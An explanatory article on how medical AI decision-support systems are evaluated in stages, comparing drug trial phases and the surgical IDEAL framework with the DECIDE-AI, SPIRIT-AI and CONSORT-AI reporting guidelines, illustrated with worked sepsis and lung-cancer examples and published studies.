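# Staged clinical evaluation of medical AI: DECIDE-AI, SPIRIT-AI, CONSORT-AI and what they show about testing general AI systems

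## What are trial phases, and how were they adapted to medical AI?

Staged clinical evaluation means testing a new treatment on people in steps, starting with a few closely watched patients or volunteers and moving to larger groups only if the earlier results allow it. Drug developers work this way, and surgeons have had their own version since 2009. Medical researchers have since adapted the idea to artificial intelligence, mainly to decision support systems, which are software that advises a clinician or patient on a particular case and leaves the decision to that person. They have done this largely through three checklists. SPIRIT-AI (2020) covers the written plans of randomised trials, CONSORT-AI (2020) covers the reports of those trials, and DECIDE-AI (2022) covers reports of a system's first small-scale use on real patients.

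The checklists suit systems with a stated intended use, meaning a named condition, patient group, set of users and setting. A large language model can do many tasks its developer never listed. The medical sequence comes from drug testing, and how much of it could carry over to such models depends on what each step is for.

### The order of drug testing

Before a company in the United States gives a new drug to anyone, it must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its animal results, manufacturing details and study plans. The FDA then has 30 days to let the study begin or put it on hold. The FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, describes the four trial phases that follow, with typical numbers.

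Phase 1 lasts several months and involves 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers. Researchers raise the dose to find out how much the body tolerates and what the immediate side effects are. In phase 2, they give the drug to up to several hundred patients who have the disease. That is too few to show whether the drug works, but enough to reveal more side effects and help plan the next study. Phase 3 tests whether the drug benefits patients, using 300 to 3,000 of them over one to four years. In phase 4, researchers follow several thousand patients after the drug is approved.

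The main argument for testing drugs in small trials before large ones is that most drugs fail. By the FDA's figures, about 70% of drugs pass phase 1, 33% of those pass phase 2, and 25 to 30% of the remainder pass phase 3. At those rates, 23 of every 100 drugs entering phase 1 reach phase 3, and the other 77 are dropped before a large trial exposes thousands of people to them. Six or seven of the 23 pass phase 3.

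Large trials are still necessary in the end, because small studies miss rare harms. A side effect that affects one patient in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of appearing even once among 50 volunteers. Among 3,000 people taking the drug, the chance is about 95%.

### What makes a comparison fair

Suppose a hospital buys software that marks suspected lung cancers on chest X-rays, and some of its radiologists start using it. A year later, their patients are doing better than other radiologists' patients. The software may be the reason, but the keenest radiologists may have started using it first, or those who use it may work the day shift, when the sickest patients are less likely to arrive.

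A randomised trial removes that doubt by letting chance decide whose X-rays go through the software. With enough patients, the two groups will be similar in age, illness and everything else, including things nobody measured, so a difference in results can be attributed to the software. The group without the software is the comparator, and a radiologist reads its X-rays in the ordinary way. Medical researchers consider well-run randomised trials the most reliable evidence on the benefits of care. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025), the current general checklist for reports of such trials, opens with this judgement.

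Randomising individual patients can make the trial arms harder to compare when the intervention is advice. A radiologist who sees the software's marks on half of the scans may learn from them and read the other half differently. Cluster randomisation avoids this by assigning whole groups, such as all patients of one radiologist, to the same arm. It usually requires a larger study, since patients of the same doctor tend to resemble one another.

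The hospital must also choose which outcomes to measure. Process outcomes, such as the time until a radiologist reads the scan or the share of cancers reported, measure how the hospital gave care. Survival is a patient outcome. A process outcome can improve without any change in survival, for instance if the software finds tumours a week earlier but patients then wait an extra week for a biopsy. Process outcomes are quicker and cheaper to measure, so a reader of any AI trial needs to check which kind it reports.

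### How advice differs from a drug

A swallowed tablet acts on the body directly, but a decision support system affects patients only through someone who reads its output and decides whether to trust it and act. A tired nurse may dismiss a correct alert, or a trusting doctor may follow a wrong one and harm the patient. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022), which introduced DECIDE-AI, therefore treats the system, its users and their workplace as one intervention. It calls for attention to human factors, meaning how people and a system affect each other's work, including usability, workload, training and reliance. Aviation and the energy industry study these routinely, but few clinical AI studies had reported on them when the paper appeared.

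Software also depends on local data in a way that drugs do not. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model from Toronto that reads ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys and predicts which kidneys are obstructed and will need surgery. The paper measures performance by AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen obstructed kidney a higher score than a randomly chosen unobstructed one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The model scored 0.90 on held-back images from the original collection, but only 0.50 on 523 kidneys from new patients scanned between August and December 2020, all of which it labelled obstructed.

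The score was low because the training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. The team had first suspected differences in the patients, since the new infants were younger and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, but adding age and side to the model raised the score only to 0.51. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, the score rose to about 0.85, and after retraining, the model scored about 0.91 on a third set of 711 kidneys. Researchers call such a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on dataset shift. This shift had nothing to do with medicine, and more testing on the old images would not have revealed it.

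AI software can also change after its trial, whereas a drug that passes phase 3 is sold as the same compound. A company can update its product in every hospital overnight. The trial result applies to the version tested and may not hold for the next one.

### The surgical model

Surgeons already knew two of these difficulties: results depend on who is operating, and the people who invent a technique keep changing it while they learn. Meetings at Balliol College, Oxford, between 2007 and 2009 led to the IDEAL framework, named after its stages: Idea, Development, Exploration, Assessment and Long-term study. *No Surgical Innovation Without Evaluation* (Hirst, Philippou and colleagues, 2019) updated the framework and attached a question to each stage. Stage 1 is the first use in a patient, where the question is what the new treatment is and why it is needed. Stage 3 is a comparison with current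 practice, usually in a randomised trial, and stage 4 is monitoring for late or rare harms. Most of what IDEAL adds to the drug phases is in stages 2a and 2b.

In stage 2a, a few surgeons, usually in one hospital, treat a few tens of patients and deliberately change the procedure as they go. They do not need a comparison group. Hirst and colleagues want them to report every case in order, the patients they turned down, and when and why they made each change, so that other surgeons do not repeat a modification that failed. Hirst and colleagues cite a two-surgeon team that developed a robot-assisted operation to remove the oesophagus and published each patient's blood loss, operating time and complications, starting with the first robotic case. The stage ends when the procedure is stable enough for other hospitals to copy.

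Stage 2b involves more surgeons, several hospitals and commonly more than 100 patients. Surgeons use it to find out whether a randomised trial is possible and what that trial should measure. They have to agree on which patients are suitable and which variants still count as the same operation. They also need to know the learning curve, the rate at which results improve with practice, because otherwise a trial may compare experts in the old method with beginners in the new one.

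A study of uterine fibroids in 20 centres shows how such groundwork can prevent a wasted trial. Patients chose between removal of the womb, removal of the fibroids alone and focused ultrasound. Complications and early recovery clearly differed so much between the treatments that neither was an open question, so neither could be the main outcome of a trial. Quality of life at six months was so similar that a trial would have needed a huge number of patients to find a difference. Recurrence of the fibroids remained as a question a trial could answer.

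Vasey and colleagues kept the emphasis in phases 1 and 2 on safety and performance before any large test of benefit. They also adopted the expectation from IDEAL that the intervention will change and that its users will differ from one another and learn as they use it. Peter McCulloch, who chairs the IDEAL Collaboration, is also the last author of the DECIDE-AI paper.

Experience in surgery also suggests that researchers may ignore or misapply stages that no authority enforces. *Examining the application of the IDEAL framework in the reporting and evaluation of innovative invasive procedures* (2024) describes IDEAL as not widely applied and not always used appropriately. Teams that use it decide for themselves which stage their study is in. In one of the 104 studies in *Identifying and reporting modifications to surgical innovation* (2025), the team labelled its work with 37 patients stage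 1. Another team counted a laboratory simulation as stage 1 and its first three patients as stage 2a, one stage later than the framework would place them.

### The sequence for AI and its guidelines

A figure in the DECIDE-AI paper compares the three pathways. The table is based on that figure and adds the guidelines that cover each step for AI.

| Purpose | Drugs | Surgery | AI in healthcare | AI guideline |
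|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development before use on patients | Preclinical studies | IDEAL stage 0 | In silico evaluation | TRIPOD+AI, STARD-AI |
| Check on current patients without effect on care | No equivalent | No equivalent | Silent evaluation | STARD-AI, for accuracy only |
| Safety and usefulness at small scale | Phases 1 and 2 | IDEAL stages 1, 2a and 2b | Early live evaluation | DECIDE-AI |
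| Safety and benefit at large scale | Phase 3 | IDEAL stage 3 | Randomised trial | SPIRIT-AI, CONSORT-AI |
| Monitoring in use | Phase 4 | IDEAL stage 4 | Monitoring | None of these |

In silico evaluation means testing a model on stored data or simulated cases, outside the clinic. Two guidelines cover different kinds of claim from this work. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items for studies of prediction models, which estimate the probability that a patient has a condition or will develop it. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers studies of how accurately a test detects a condition, and adds or changes 18 items in an older list.

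In silent evaluation, or shadow mode, a hospital runs a model on current cases and hides the output from staff. Drugs and surgery have no equivalent step, because even giving a patient a tablet affects the patient. The Toronto team found its file-format fault this way, at no risk to the infants. A British project used the same method to test software that ranks abnormal chest X-rays. According to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026), hospital managers could approve the test as a service evaluation because it did not change anyone's care. Because the output is hidden, however, the method cannot show what clinicians would do with it. Silent evaluation is also the least settled of the five steps. The scoping review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) found that its methods vary and that no standard exists.

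DECIDE-AI covers early live evaluation, the first small-scale use in which the output affects real patients' care. If the results justify a randomised trial, the investigators write their plan with SPIRIT-AI and report the results with CONSORT-AI. *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presented SPIRIT-AI as an extension of the general SPIRIT checklist of 2013, and CONSORT-AI extends the CONSORT checklist of 2010. Both general checklists have since been updated. The *SPIRIT 2025 Statement* (2025) has 34 items and its CONSORT counterpart has 30, so a team starting a trial now has to fit AI items from 2020 to newer general checklists. For monitoring after adoption, *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how hospitals watch, adapt and retire their models.

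DECIDE-AI applies to a stage of evaluation, while the other four guidelines each apply to a study design. Suppose a team tries a new alert for blood poisoning on its first 40 patients. DECIDE-AI applies whether the team follows a single group over time or assigns patients at random, because this is the system's first live use. CONSORT-AI applies only if patients are assigned at random, in which case the team could fill in both checklists. A guideline tied to a stage suits early work, where the sensible design varies with the tool and the team may still be changing the software.

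### Reporting, conduct and approval

All five documents are reporting guidelines, which list what a paper or plan must state. They do not license products or require anyone to run a trial. They also don't require a team to have done everything on the list. For example, DECIDE-AI has an item on learning curves, and a paper can satisfy it by stating that the team did not study them and why. Vasey and colleagues warn against reading a completed checklist as a sign of good methods. A weak study can report every item, though complete reporting makes its weaknesses easier for readers to find.

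Rules on how to conduct a study come mainly from methodological guidance and ethics committees, while regulators decide on approval. For drugs, the regulator's requirements also keep the trial phases in order, because a company needs adequate data from two large controlled trials before it applies to the FDA to sell its product. The requirements for selling AI devices in the United States are different. HealthDay reported that researchers could link only 2.5% of the 1,357 AI devices cleared by early December 2025 to a registered prospective trial.

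## What does DECIDE-AI ask about the first use on real patients?

DECIDE-AI lists what researchers should report about early live evaluation, the step in which a hospital finds out what its staff will do with a model's output. The hospital may not know this even after testing the model on stored data and running it silently.

### The missing studies

When Vasey and colleagues wrote DECIDE-AI, some algorithms already matched human experts on stored data, but there was little good evidence that they improved clinicians' work or patients' health. Researchers call this gap the AI chasm. One proposed cause is that teams lack the money and skills to turn a model into a working tool. Another is that researchers neglected small early studies of clinicians using the tool. Guidelines existed or were in preparation for work on stored data and for large trials, but not for the small early studies in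 between, few of which had been published.

Earlier tests cannot replace studies of the first use on real patients. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* explains that testing a model on another hospital's records shows whether it works on new patients. Silent evaluation also shows whether the data arrive reliably and whether there would be too many alerts to handle. Neither shows how clinicians respond, so a study can be prospective (collecting data as events happen) and still provide no evidence of benefit.

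Only eight of the 20 studies in *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (2026) tested a tool live or prospectively in an emergency department. Some tools performed worse across several hospitals than they had on past records, although deaths among high-risk patients still fell.

### How the experts chose the items

The guideline came out of a Delphi process, a survey in which experts rate proposals, see how the others rated them, and rate again. The organisers started with 54 candidate items. In the first round, 123 experts scored each item's importance from 1 to 9 and proposed 64 more. The organisers merged and reworded the items into a list of 53, which 138 experts rated in the second round. Vasey and colleagues count 151 experts from 18 countries, 110 of whom took part in both rounds. They included clinicians, engineers, regulators,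 journal editors and patient representatives.

A consensus group of 16 then met online in June 2021 and voted anonymously on every item. An item needed 80% of the votes to be included. The group accepted 17 AI-specific items, made up of 28 subitems, and 10 generic items, such as the study's objectives, statistical methods and conflicts of interest.

The organisers dropped two items on cost after the first round. They were the only items with a median score below 7, and many experts regarded economics as a separate matter. A team can therefore complete the checklist without addressing whether its tool is worth the price.

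### Intended use, patients and users

An invented example shows what the AI-specific items are for. Suppose a hospital has software that estimates every hour how likely each patient is to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors treat with antibiotics. When the estimate passes a threshold, the software sends an alert to a nurse's phone. The model did well on stored records and in a silent run. The hospital now switches the alerts on for 12 weeks on one medical ward and one surgical ward, which treat 400 patients in that time.

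The report should first state the intended use: the condition, the patients, current practice, the users, how the tool fits into their work and the hoped-for effect. Here the patients are adults on general wards, where nurses normally measure temperature, pulse and blood pressure every four hours. A nurse who gets an alert should examine the patient within 30 minutes and call a doctor if worried. The hospital hopes for earlier antibiotics and fewer deaths. Without such a statement, a company could cite good results from these wards when selling the software to emergency departments, where patients arrive with no earlier measurements. At the end, the authors have to discuss whether their results support the intended use.

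The team also describes how it selected patients and, separately, how it selected data. The sepsis software needs a recent blood test, and 60 of the 400 patients did not have one on their first day. If the team leaves those days out of its analysis without saying so, the software will look more accurate than it was for the nurses who used it. The checklist therefore includes the amount of missing input data.

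DECIDE-AI also asks researchers to report how they recruited users, how experienced those users were and what training they had, because a tool may succeed only with enthusiastic users. In the example, all 40 nurses on the two wards had an hour's training, but the hospital picked the surgical ward because its senior nurse had helped design the alert. Nurses elsewhere will probably be less enthusiastic about it.

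This effect seems to have been large at one European university hospital. Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, describes a language model that doctors could question from within patients' records. In a one-month pilot, 28 physicians held 482 conversations with it, or about 17 each. After the hospital-wide launch, 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations in five months, or about three per person per month. The comparison is rough, since some users probably started late, but the pilot group seems to have been far keener than the staff as a whole. Users also gave less feedback after the pilot, and Yuksel concludes that hospitals need automated monitoring as well as user feedback.

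### The system and the ward around it

In DECIDE-AI, the AI system includes the algorithm, the software around it and the hardware it runs on, so the nurses' phones are part of what the hospital is testing. DECIDE-AI asks researchers to identify the version and type of algorithm, describe the patients in the training data and report earlier test results. It also asks them to explain where the inputs come from, how the software processes them and what it does when some are missing, and to describe what the user sees, if possible with a picture.

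These details help readers spot dataset shift and data-handling faults, like the file-format fault that disabled the Toronto kidney model. Suppose the sepsis model was trained on data from intensive care patients, whose monitors record blood pressure continuously. On an ordinary ward, the software fills the hours between measurements with the last known value. A patient who starts to deteriorate soon after one measurement will look stable in the data until the next, up to four hours later. A doctor who reads this in the report can predict that some alerts will come late.

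Two further groups of items deal with what happened on the ward. Under implementation, DECIDE-AI asks authors to describe the setting and who made the final decision, then report how often people used the system, whether they used it as planned and whether it changed the way they worked. In the first six weeks, the sepsis software sent 150 alerts, and nurses opened 130 of them within half an hour. Almost all of the other 20 came at night, when the two wards shared one phone. If patients did worse at night, the hospital should buy another phone rather than retrain the model, because retraining would not help nurses open the alerts sooner.

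Under human–computer agreement, authors report how often users followed the system's advice and why they departed from it. The nurses dismissed 80 of the 130 alerts they opened, in 65 cases because a doctor had already started antibiotics. Many of those alerts would have counted as correct predictions in a test on stored data, but they came too late to help anyone on the ward.

### Errors and harm

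The authors have to explain how they defined a significant error and how they looked for one. The search method matters because if the hospital reviews only the alerts, it will find the false alarms but not the patients with sepsis whom the software missed. Suppose instead that two doctors review every case of sepsis on the wards, with or without an alert, and find 20 cases, four of which the software missed.

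For each type of error, the report gives the rate, the apparent cause, whether the team could correct it and what it might have done to patients. The errors may come from the algorithm, the supporting equipment or the users. In the example, the server also failed for six hours one Sunday, and no one on the wards noticed.

DECIDE-AI asks authors to report harm separately, including indirect harm. One nurse put off calling a doctor about a feverish patient because she was reassured that the software had sent no alert. A study of the algorithm alone would not have detected this delay.

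A study this small can miss rare harms, as in drug testing. Even if none of the 400 patients had been seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as about 1 in 130, at the usual 95% confidence level. At this stage, knowing what causes errors is more useful than knowing how often they happen, because the team can often remove a cause before exposing more patients to it.

### Human factors, learning and changes

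Sound advice can still fail if the system presenting it is awkward to use. The human factors items cover how the researchers studied this, which tasks and users they observed, and the results of a usability evaluation, which tests whether the intended users can do what they need to do effectively, efficiently and without frustration. In the example, researchers watch ten nurses at work and find that the alert sounds the same as a patient's call bell. They also find that recording why an alert was wrong takes two minutes, so busy nurses pick the first reason on the list. This second finding casts doubt on the 65 dismissals, and the team should check a sample of them against the patients' drug charts.

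Authors also report the users' learning curve. In the example, the typical time from an alert to a nurse's examination falls from 40 minutes in the first week to 15 in the fifth, and stays there. A trial that counted results from the first day could therefore underestimate the benefit. Nurses may also respond more slowly each week if they tire of false alarms.

The item on modifications covers every change to the system during the study, with its date, the reason for it and any difference in results afterwards. Because so many alerts concerned patients already on antibiotics, the developers silence those alerts after week six. In the second six weeks the software sends 70 alerts, down from 150, and catches seven of ten sepsis cases, down from nine of ten. With so few cases the drop could easily be due to chance, but all three missed patients were recovering from surgery and taking antibiotics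 to prevent an infection, and the new rule had silenced their alerts.

Readers could not have seen this fault in a report that gave only the totals, 220 alerts and 16 of 20 cases caught. Those totals also don't match the results of any version used on a ward.

Under the remaining AI-specific items, the title should identify the study as an early clinical evaluation. Authors should also state whether they used any particular method to meet an ethical aim, such as checking that the alert works equally well for men and women, and whether other researchers can obtain the data and code.

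Before starting a randomised trial, the hospital should rewrite the antibiotic rule, give each ward its own phone at night and try the new version for a few more weeks. If the late alerts persist, the model may need retraining on ward patients, and a large trial would waste money until that is done. If they stop, the hospital can use the study's findings to design the trial. Nurses need about five weeks of practice before their results count. Since they learn from the alerts, the trial should randomise whole wards. Because 5% of the patients developed sepsis, a trial that needs 1,000 cases will need about 20,000 patients.

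### What the experts disagreed about

After long discussion, the experts decided that a system's users are study participants, not merely its operators, because researchers collect data about them and their experience can change the result. Researchers in the sepsis study may therefore need consent from the nurses as well as the patients. The number of users also limits what a study can prove. The sepsis study has 400 patients but only 40 nurses, so its sample size for questions about how nurses respond to alerts is 40.

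A comparison group is optional. Most of the studies that Vasey and colleagues found had one, usually the same clinicians working without the AI. It can help researchers estimate how large an effect to expect in a trial, but they can often get that estimate from past data instead, and small studies rarely have enough patients and users to show that one group did better. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether the system caused an improvement. That seems acceptable for a study meant to find faults, as long as the researchers do not claim a benefit.

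The experts also disagreed about changing the system during a study. Some researchers consider unplanned changes impermissible in a trial that compares treatments, because they make it unclear what the trial tested. Early studies usually don't aim to reach a verdict of that kind, so the experts accepted repeated redesign if the team does it safely and reports it openly. The later trial can then test an improved version that no longer changes. Surgeons following the IDEAL framework work in the same way.

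The group left interpretability off the list because there was no accepted way to measure it. Interpretability means how far a user can understand why the system gave a certain output. Its supporters argued that it builds trust and helps clinicians weigh the output against everything else they know about a patient. Others replied that advice can be valuable even if no one can explain it.

DECIDE-AI left out users' trust for the same reason, although the experts agreed that trust affects how much influence a system has and that it changes with experience. Vasey and colleagues admit that consensus methods favour caution, because only widely accepted ideas get enough votes. In the sepsis example, the item on agreement would show that nurses dismissed many alerts, but no item would directly measure the misplaced trust of the nurse who waited for an alert.

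Some experts wanted researchers to study human factors before the first live use and report them separately. DECIDE-AI still includes human factors because even a careful simulation will miss problems that appear on a working ward. Others objected that no single article could hold everything on the checklist, so authors can cite their protocol or earlier papers and put details in supplements.

Vasey and colleagues also acknowledge limits in how they made the guideline. Despite efforts to recruit widely, the experts came disproportionately from Europe and especially from Britain. Of the 30 who volunteered without an invitation, 25 were from there. Clinicians and engineers outnumbered the other professions. The first list of items may have had gaps because there were few early live studies to learn from, though the experts' suggestions filled some of them. The guideline rests on the organisers'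 belief that AI will support clinicians for the foreseeable future and not replace them, so it offers little guidance on systems that act without a clinician's decision.

### Studies that have used it

Some papers that cite DECIDE-AI do not describe live use. *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes* (2026) includes a completed checklist, but its six clinicians rated answers to questions about 12 diabetes cases in a simulation. This does not meet DECIDE-AI's definition of a live evaluation, because no patient's care depended on the answers. *Development, Implementation, and Assessment of a Computer Decision Support System* (2026) applies the checklist to a tool for managing the blood thinner warfarin that uses fixed rules and no machine learning. That extension makes more sense, since nurses can misread or ignore a fixed rule as easily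 as advice from an AI. The review *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* uses the checklist to judge the quality of other studies, although Vasey and colleagues warn that good reporting does not prove good methods.

A study from Kenya is closer to what DECIDE-AI was written for. *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* (Kuria, Kamau and colleagues, 2026) describes AIFYA, a tablet tool built on a version of the language model GPT-4. A nurse or doctor enters a newborn's details, and AIFYA lists recommended checks and treatments, each with a link to the relevant page of the national protocols. The user must accept, change or reject every recommendation before continuing. Between September 2024 and June 2025, staff at three public hospitals in Bungoma County used it for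 532 babies. The researchers trained 50 health workers for two days and required a score of at least 80% on a test before anyone could use the tool.

Specialists in newborn care reviewed AIFYA's recommendations in 118 cases and rated 88 correct, 18 partly correct and 12 incorrect, meaning potentially unsafe or contrary to the guidelines. The cited page supported the recommendation in 113 of the cases. This matters for planning a trial because a correct link can accompany advice that is wrong for the baby in question. In a set of 40 difficult dosing cases, most of the disagreements concerned weight-based doses for extremely premature babies, and the developers then revised the dosing calculations and safety limits.

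Staff conducted 35% of sessions without an internet connection. Of the 33 workers who answered a survey, 92% found the tool useful, but about half named over-dependence on it as their main concern. The time from a baby's first assessment to a documented decision stayed at about 23 minutes.

Compared with the checklist, the report has gaps that matter for the next step. AIFYA recorded every time a user overrode its advice, but Kuria and colleagues do not report how often that happened, so readers cannot tell whether staff caught the incorrect recommendations, which is the purpose of human supervision. They describe their findings as evidence of safety but report no count of harms to babies. They also do not show whether the revised dosing calculations made fewer errors. The specialists reviewed only cases with complete information, so the tool may do worse when details are missing. Basic figures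 also vary within the paper, which gives the number of hospitals as two, three and four and the number of babies as both 532 and 550.

Adherence to the newborn protocols rose during the study, and the odds of adherence increased by about 5% a month. Kuria and colleagues do not attribute the rise to AIFYA, because there was no comparison group and the training or being observed could have had the same effect. They recommend controlled trials at several sites. Before starting one, the team could answer two of the open questions with little work, by counting the overrides already in its logs and running the 40 dosing cases again on the revised version.

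## What must a randomised trial of an algorithm report?

If Kuria and colleagues run the controlled trials they recommend, they will first have to write a protocol that sets out who can take part, what they will do and measure, and how they will analyse the results. An ethics committee must approve the protocol before the first patient joins. After the trial, they will report what they did and found. SPIRIT-AI is the checklist for the protocol, and CONSORT-AI is the checklist for the report.

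A reader who has both the protocol and the report can check whether the researchers did what they planned. Suppose a protocol names deaths as the main outcome, but the report leads with the time until treatment, one of 20 outcomes the team measured. Even if the software made no difference, about one outcome in 20 would pass the usual statistical test by chance, and the team may have picked that one. Readers can detect this switch only if the protocol is public, as the *SPIRIT 2025 Statement* points out. In an AI trial, researchers can also change the software, the images it receives or the score at which it raises an alarm. The general checklists do not mention any of these by name.

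### Guidelines written ahead of the trials

The same organisers developed both guidelines in 2019 and 2020, when there were very few trials to learn from. In May 2019 they searched ClinicalTrials.gov, the American trial registry, and found 316 registered trials of AI, of which 62 were complete and seven had published results (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020, *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*). Much of the gap arose because most of the trials were unfinished, but seven is few even compared with 62. Two of the seven reports referred to the general CONSORT checklist. The organisers found no published protocols.

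The SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI developers went ahead with the guidelines because they wanted standards in place before bad habits formed. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trials of artificial intelligence interventions* (2021), a commentary on the two guidelines, describes unusually strong pressure to bring AI into health care, possibly ahead of the evidence.

CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI were developed through a Delphi survey, as DECIDE-AI later was. The organisers drew up 29 candidate items, which 103 experts rated in the first round and 91 in the second. The experts also proposed 12 more items. In January 2020, 31 of the experts met for two days in Birmingham, England, and voted on each item. An item needed 80% of the votes to be included. CONSORT-AI has 14 items and SPIRIT-AI has 15.

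The requirement to describe how a team handled poor or missing input data nearly failed, with 77% of the votes for CONSORT-AI and 73% for SPIRIT-AI. After a long discussion, the group reworded it and voted again, and it passed with 97% for both.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the experts often had no completed trial to test their ideas against. The search also left out older terms such as "expert systems", so the group did not discuss the decision support systems of the 1990s, which carried similar risks. The journal editors at the meeting reported that manuscripts often lacked basic facts about the AI, such as its version or what users were supposed to do with its output.

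### Intended use and users

Three of CONSORT-AI's items cover what the system is and what it is for. Authors should state in the title or abstract that the intervention involves AI, what type of model it uses and what they intended it to do. In the introduction, they should explain where the system fits in patients' care and who uses it.

The items on the title and abstract help researchers find the trial. Someone trying to combine all trials of AI in lung cancer will miss a report that calls the software "a novel reading platform". If the missed trials tend to have worse results, the combined estimate will be too favourable.

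The explanation in the introduction matters because hospitals can use the same software in different ways. Suppose a program looks for lung cancer on CT scans. In one hospital, a radiologist reads each scan first and then uses the program as a second check. Another hospital uses the program to set aside scans it classifies as normal, which no radiologist reads. If the program misses a cancer, the radiologist in the first hospital may already have found it, but in the second hospital nobody will find it until the patient gets worse. A trial in the first hospital is therefore no evidence that the second is safe, and readers can't tell which arrangement the trial tested unless the report describes it.

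### Which patients and which scans

Every trial report states which patients could take part, for example adults over 50 who smoke. CONSORT-AI repeats this requirement and adds a separate one for input data, because an eligible patient can still have a scan too blurred for the software. The report must state what requirements the scan, blood test or recording had to meet, and who checked this, when and how.

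Suppose that 100 patients in the software group of a trial have lung cancer. The software cannot read the scans of eight of them, and it finds 83 of the other 92 cancers. Its sensitivity, the share of people with a disease whom a test detects, is 90% for patients with readable scans but 83% for all 100 patients.

Both figures are correct, but comparing one of them with the control group's result can mislead. Suppose the control group also has 100 patients with cancer, and its radiologists read every scan, blurred or not, and find 86 cancers. If the report drops the software group's eight unreadable scans without saying so, the software will appear to do better, by 90% to 86%, although it found three fewer cancers. Random assignment made the two groups similar at the start, and removing patients from only one of them undoes that. This is a bigger problem if the eight patients moved in the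 scanner because they were short of breath, since they may have been sicker than the rest.

If the hospital scans everyone before randomisation and turns away people with unreadable scans, neither group includes them. The comparison stays fair, but it applies only to people whose scans the software can read. If the scans are taken after randomisation, Liu and colleagues treat any scan the team drops as an exclusion from the analysis, and the trial's flow diagram must show it with the reason.

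Authors should also report how much input data was missing or of poor quality, how they identified it and how they handled it, including any change to the patient's care. In the example, the hospital might pass the eight scans to a radiologist, who finds six of the cancers. The software and the radiologist would then have found 89 of the 100 cancers, three more than the control group. A hospital that uses the software without a radiologist as backup should expect to find 83. Authors should give the same information for the control group where it is relevant, because radiologists can also miss cancers on blurred scans.

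Under CONSORT-AI, a report should also describe how the team acquired, selected and processed the input before the software received it. If a report on the Toronto kidney model had left out the file format, a team trying to repeat the work with PNG images could have concluded that the model was worthless. But if a researcher picked the clearest of several scans for each patient, the trial will overstate how well the software performs on routine scans.

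These items fit scans and blood tests better than conversations. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026) note in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* that people using a language model write its input during the trial, so there is no input data to inspect beforehand.

### The site and the version

A trial report should describe how the investigators fitted the system into each site, including any special equipment, computing hardware or cloud connection it needed. It should also describe any changes to the algorithm at particular sites. Some developers fine-tune a model, training it a little further on a hospital's own data before switching it on. If the report leaves this out, a hospital that installs the standard model will expect results that only a tuned one achieved. In a trial with several sites, the overall figure may also hide a large benefit at the tuned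 sites and no benefit at the others.

The trial report should also state which version of the algorithm was used, whether earlier studies tested the same version and whether it changed during the trial. If it changed, the report should explain how and why. It should also give the regulator's identifier if there is one, because a new version of a device needs a new identifier. Without these details, a company could justify a trial with evidence from version 2, run it with version 3 and sell version 4, and readers would think all the evidence concerned one product. The guidelines do not cover systems that keep learning while in use, because the experts knew of no examples in health care.

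### What people put in and what they do with the output

Some systems need a person to prepare the input. A pathologist may choose which part of a tissue slide the software examines, or an endoscopist, a doctor who inspects the bowel with a camera, may choose the video clips that it searches for polyps. Someone who picks out the suspicious clip has already done part of the detection. If the trial used specialists with 20 years' experience and the report omits this, a clinic with newly trained staff will probably get worse results and not know why. Under CONSORT-AI, a trial report should therefore state what part people played in handling the input and what expertise and training they needed. Without this information, nobody can tell whether an error arose because the software failed or because the user departed from the instructions.

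The trial report must also specify the algorithm's output, which may be a diagnosis, a probability, a recommended action or an alarm. Some systems act directly, for example by adjusting the flow of a drug into a patient's vein. An error in the drug flow reaches the patient at once, whereas a doctor has time to disagree with a wrong probability.

Trial reports must also explain how the algorithm's output fed into decisions. Liu and colleagues give the example of a skin cancer program that produces a percentage, with surgeons removing the mole if the figure is above 80%. Suppose that, of 1,000 moles, 60 score above 80% and 150 score above 50%. If the report omits the threshold and a clinic chooses 50%, its surgeons will remove 150 moles instead of 60 using the same software. They may find more cancers and will remove more harmless moles, so the clinic can't use the trial's results to predict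 its own benefits or harms.

The report should describe the control group's information and decisions in the same way, where relevant. If doctors using the software also saw the patient's earlier scans and doctors in the control group did not, the earlier scans may explain the whole difference in results. The report must also state where decisions departed from the protocol. If surgeons ignored the 80% rule in a third of cases, the trial tested the judgement of surgeons who had seen the percentage, which is useful to know but is not the planned intervention.

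### Errors that repeat

The experts repeatedly raised safety in the survey and at the meeting. They worried that AI makes mistakes people can neither foresee nor easily notice. For example, an invisible change to a scan can reverse a program's diagnosis. They also thought one such fault could do enormous damage because software spreads so easily.

A trial's main result offers little protection against errors confined to a small group of patients. Suppose the lung cancer program misreads the scans of people with a certain metal implant, who make up one patient in 500. A trial with 2,000 patients will include about four of them, too few to affect the average. If a national health service then uses the program on a million scans a year, the program will make this mistake about 2,000 times a year. A radiologist who misreads the same kind of scan and reads 10,000 scans a year would make it about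 20 times, and colleagues would probably not make the same mistake.

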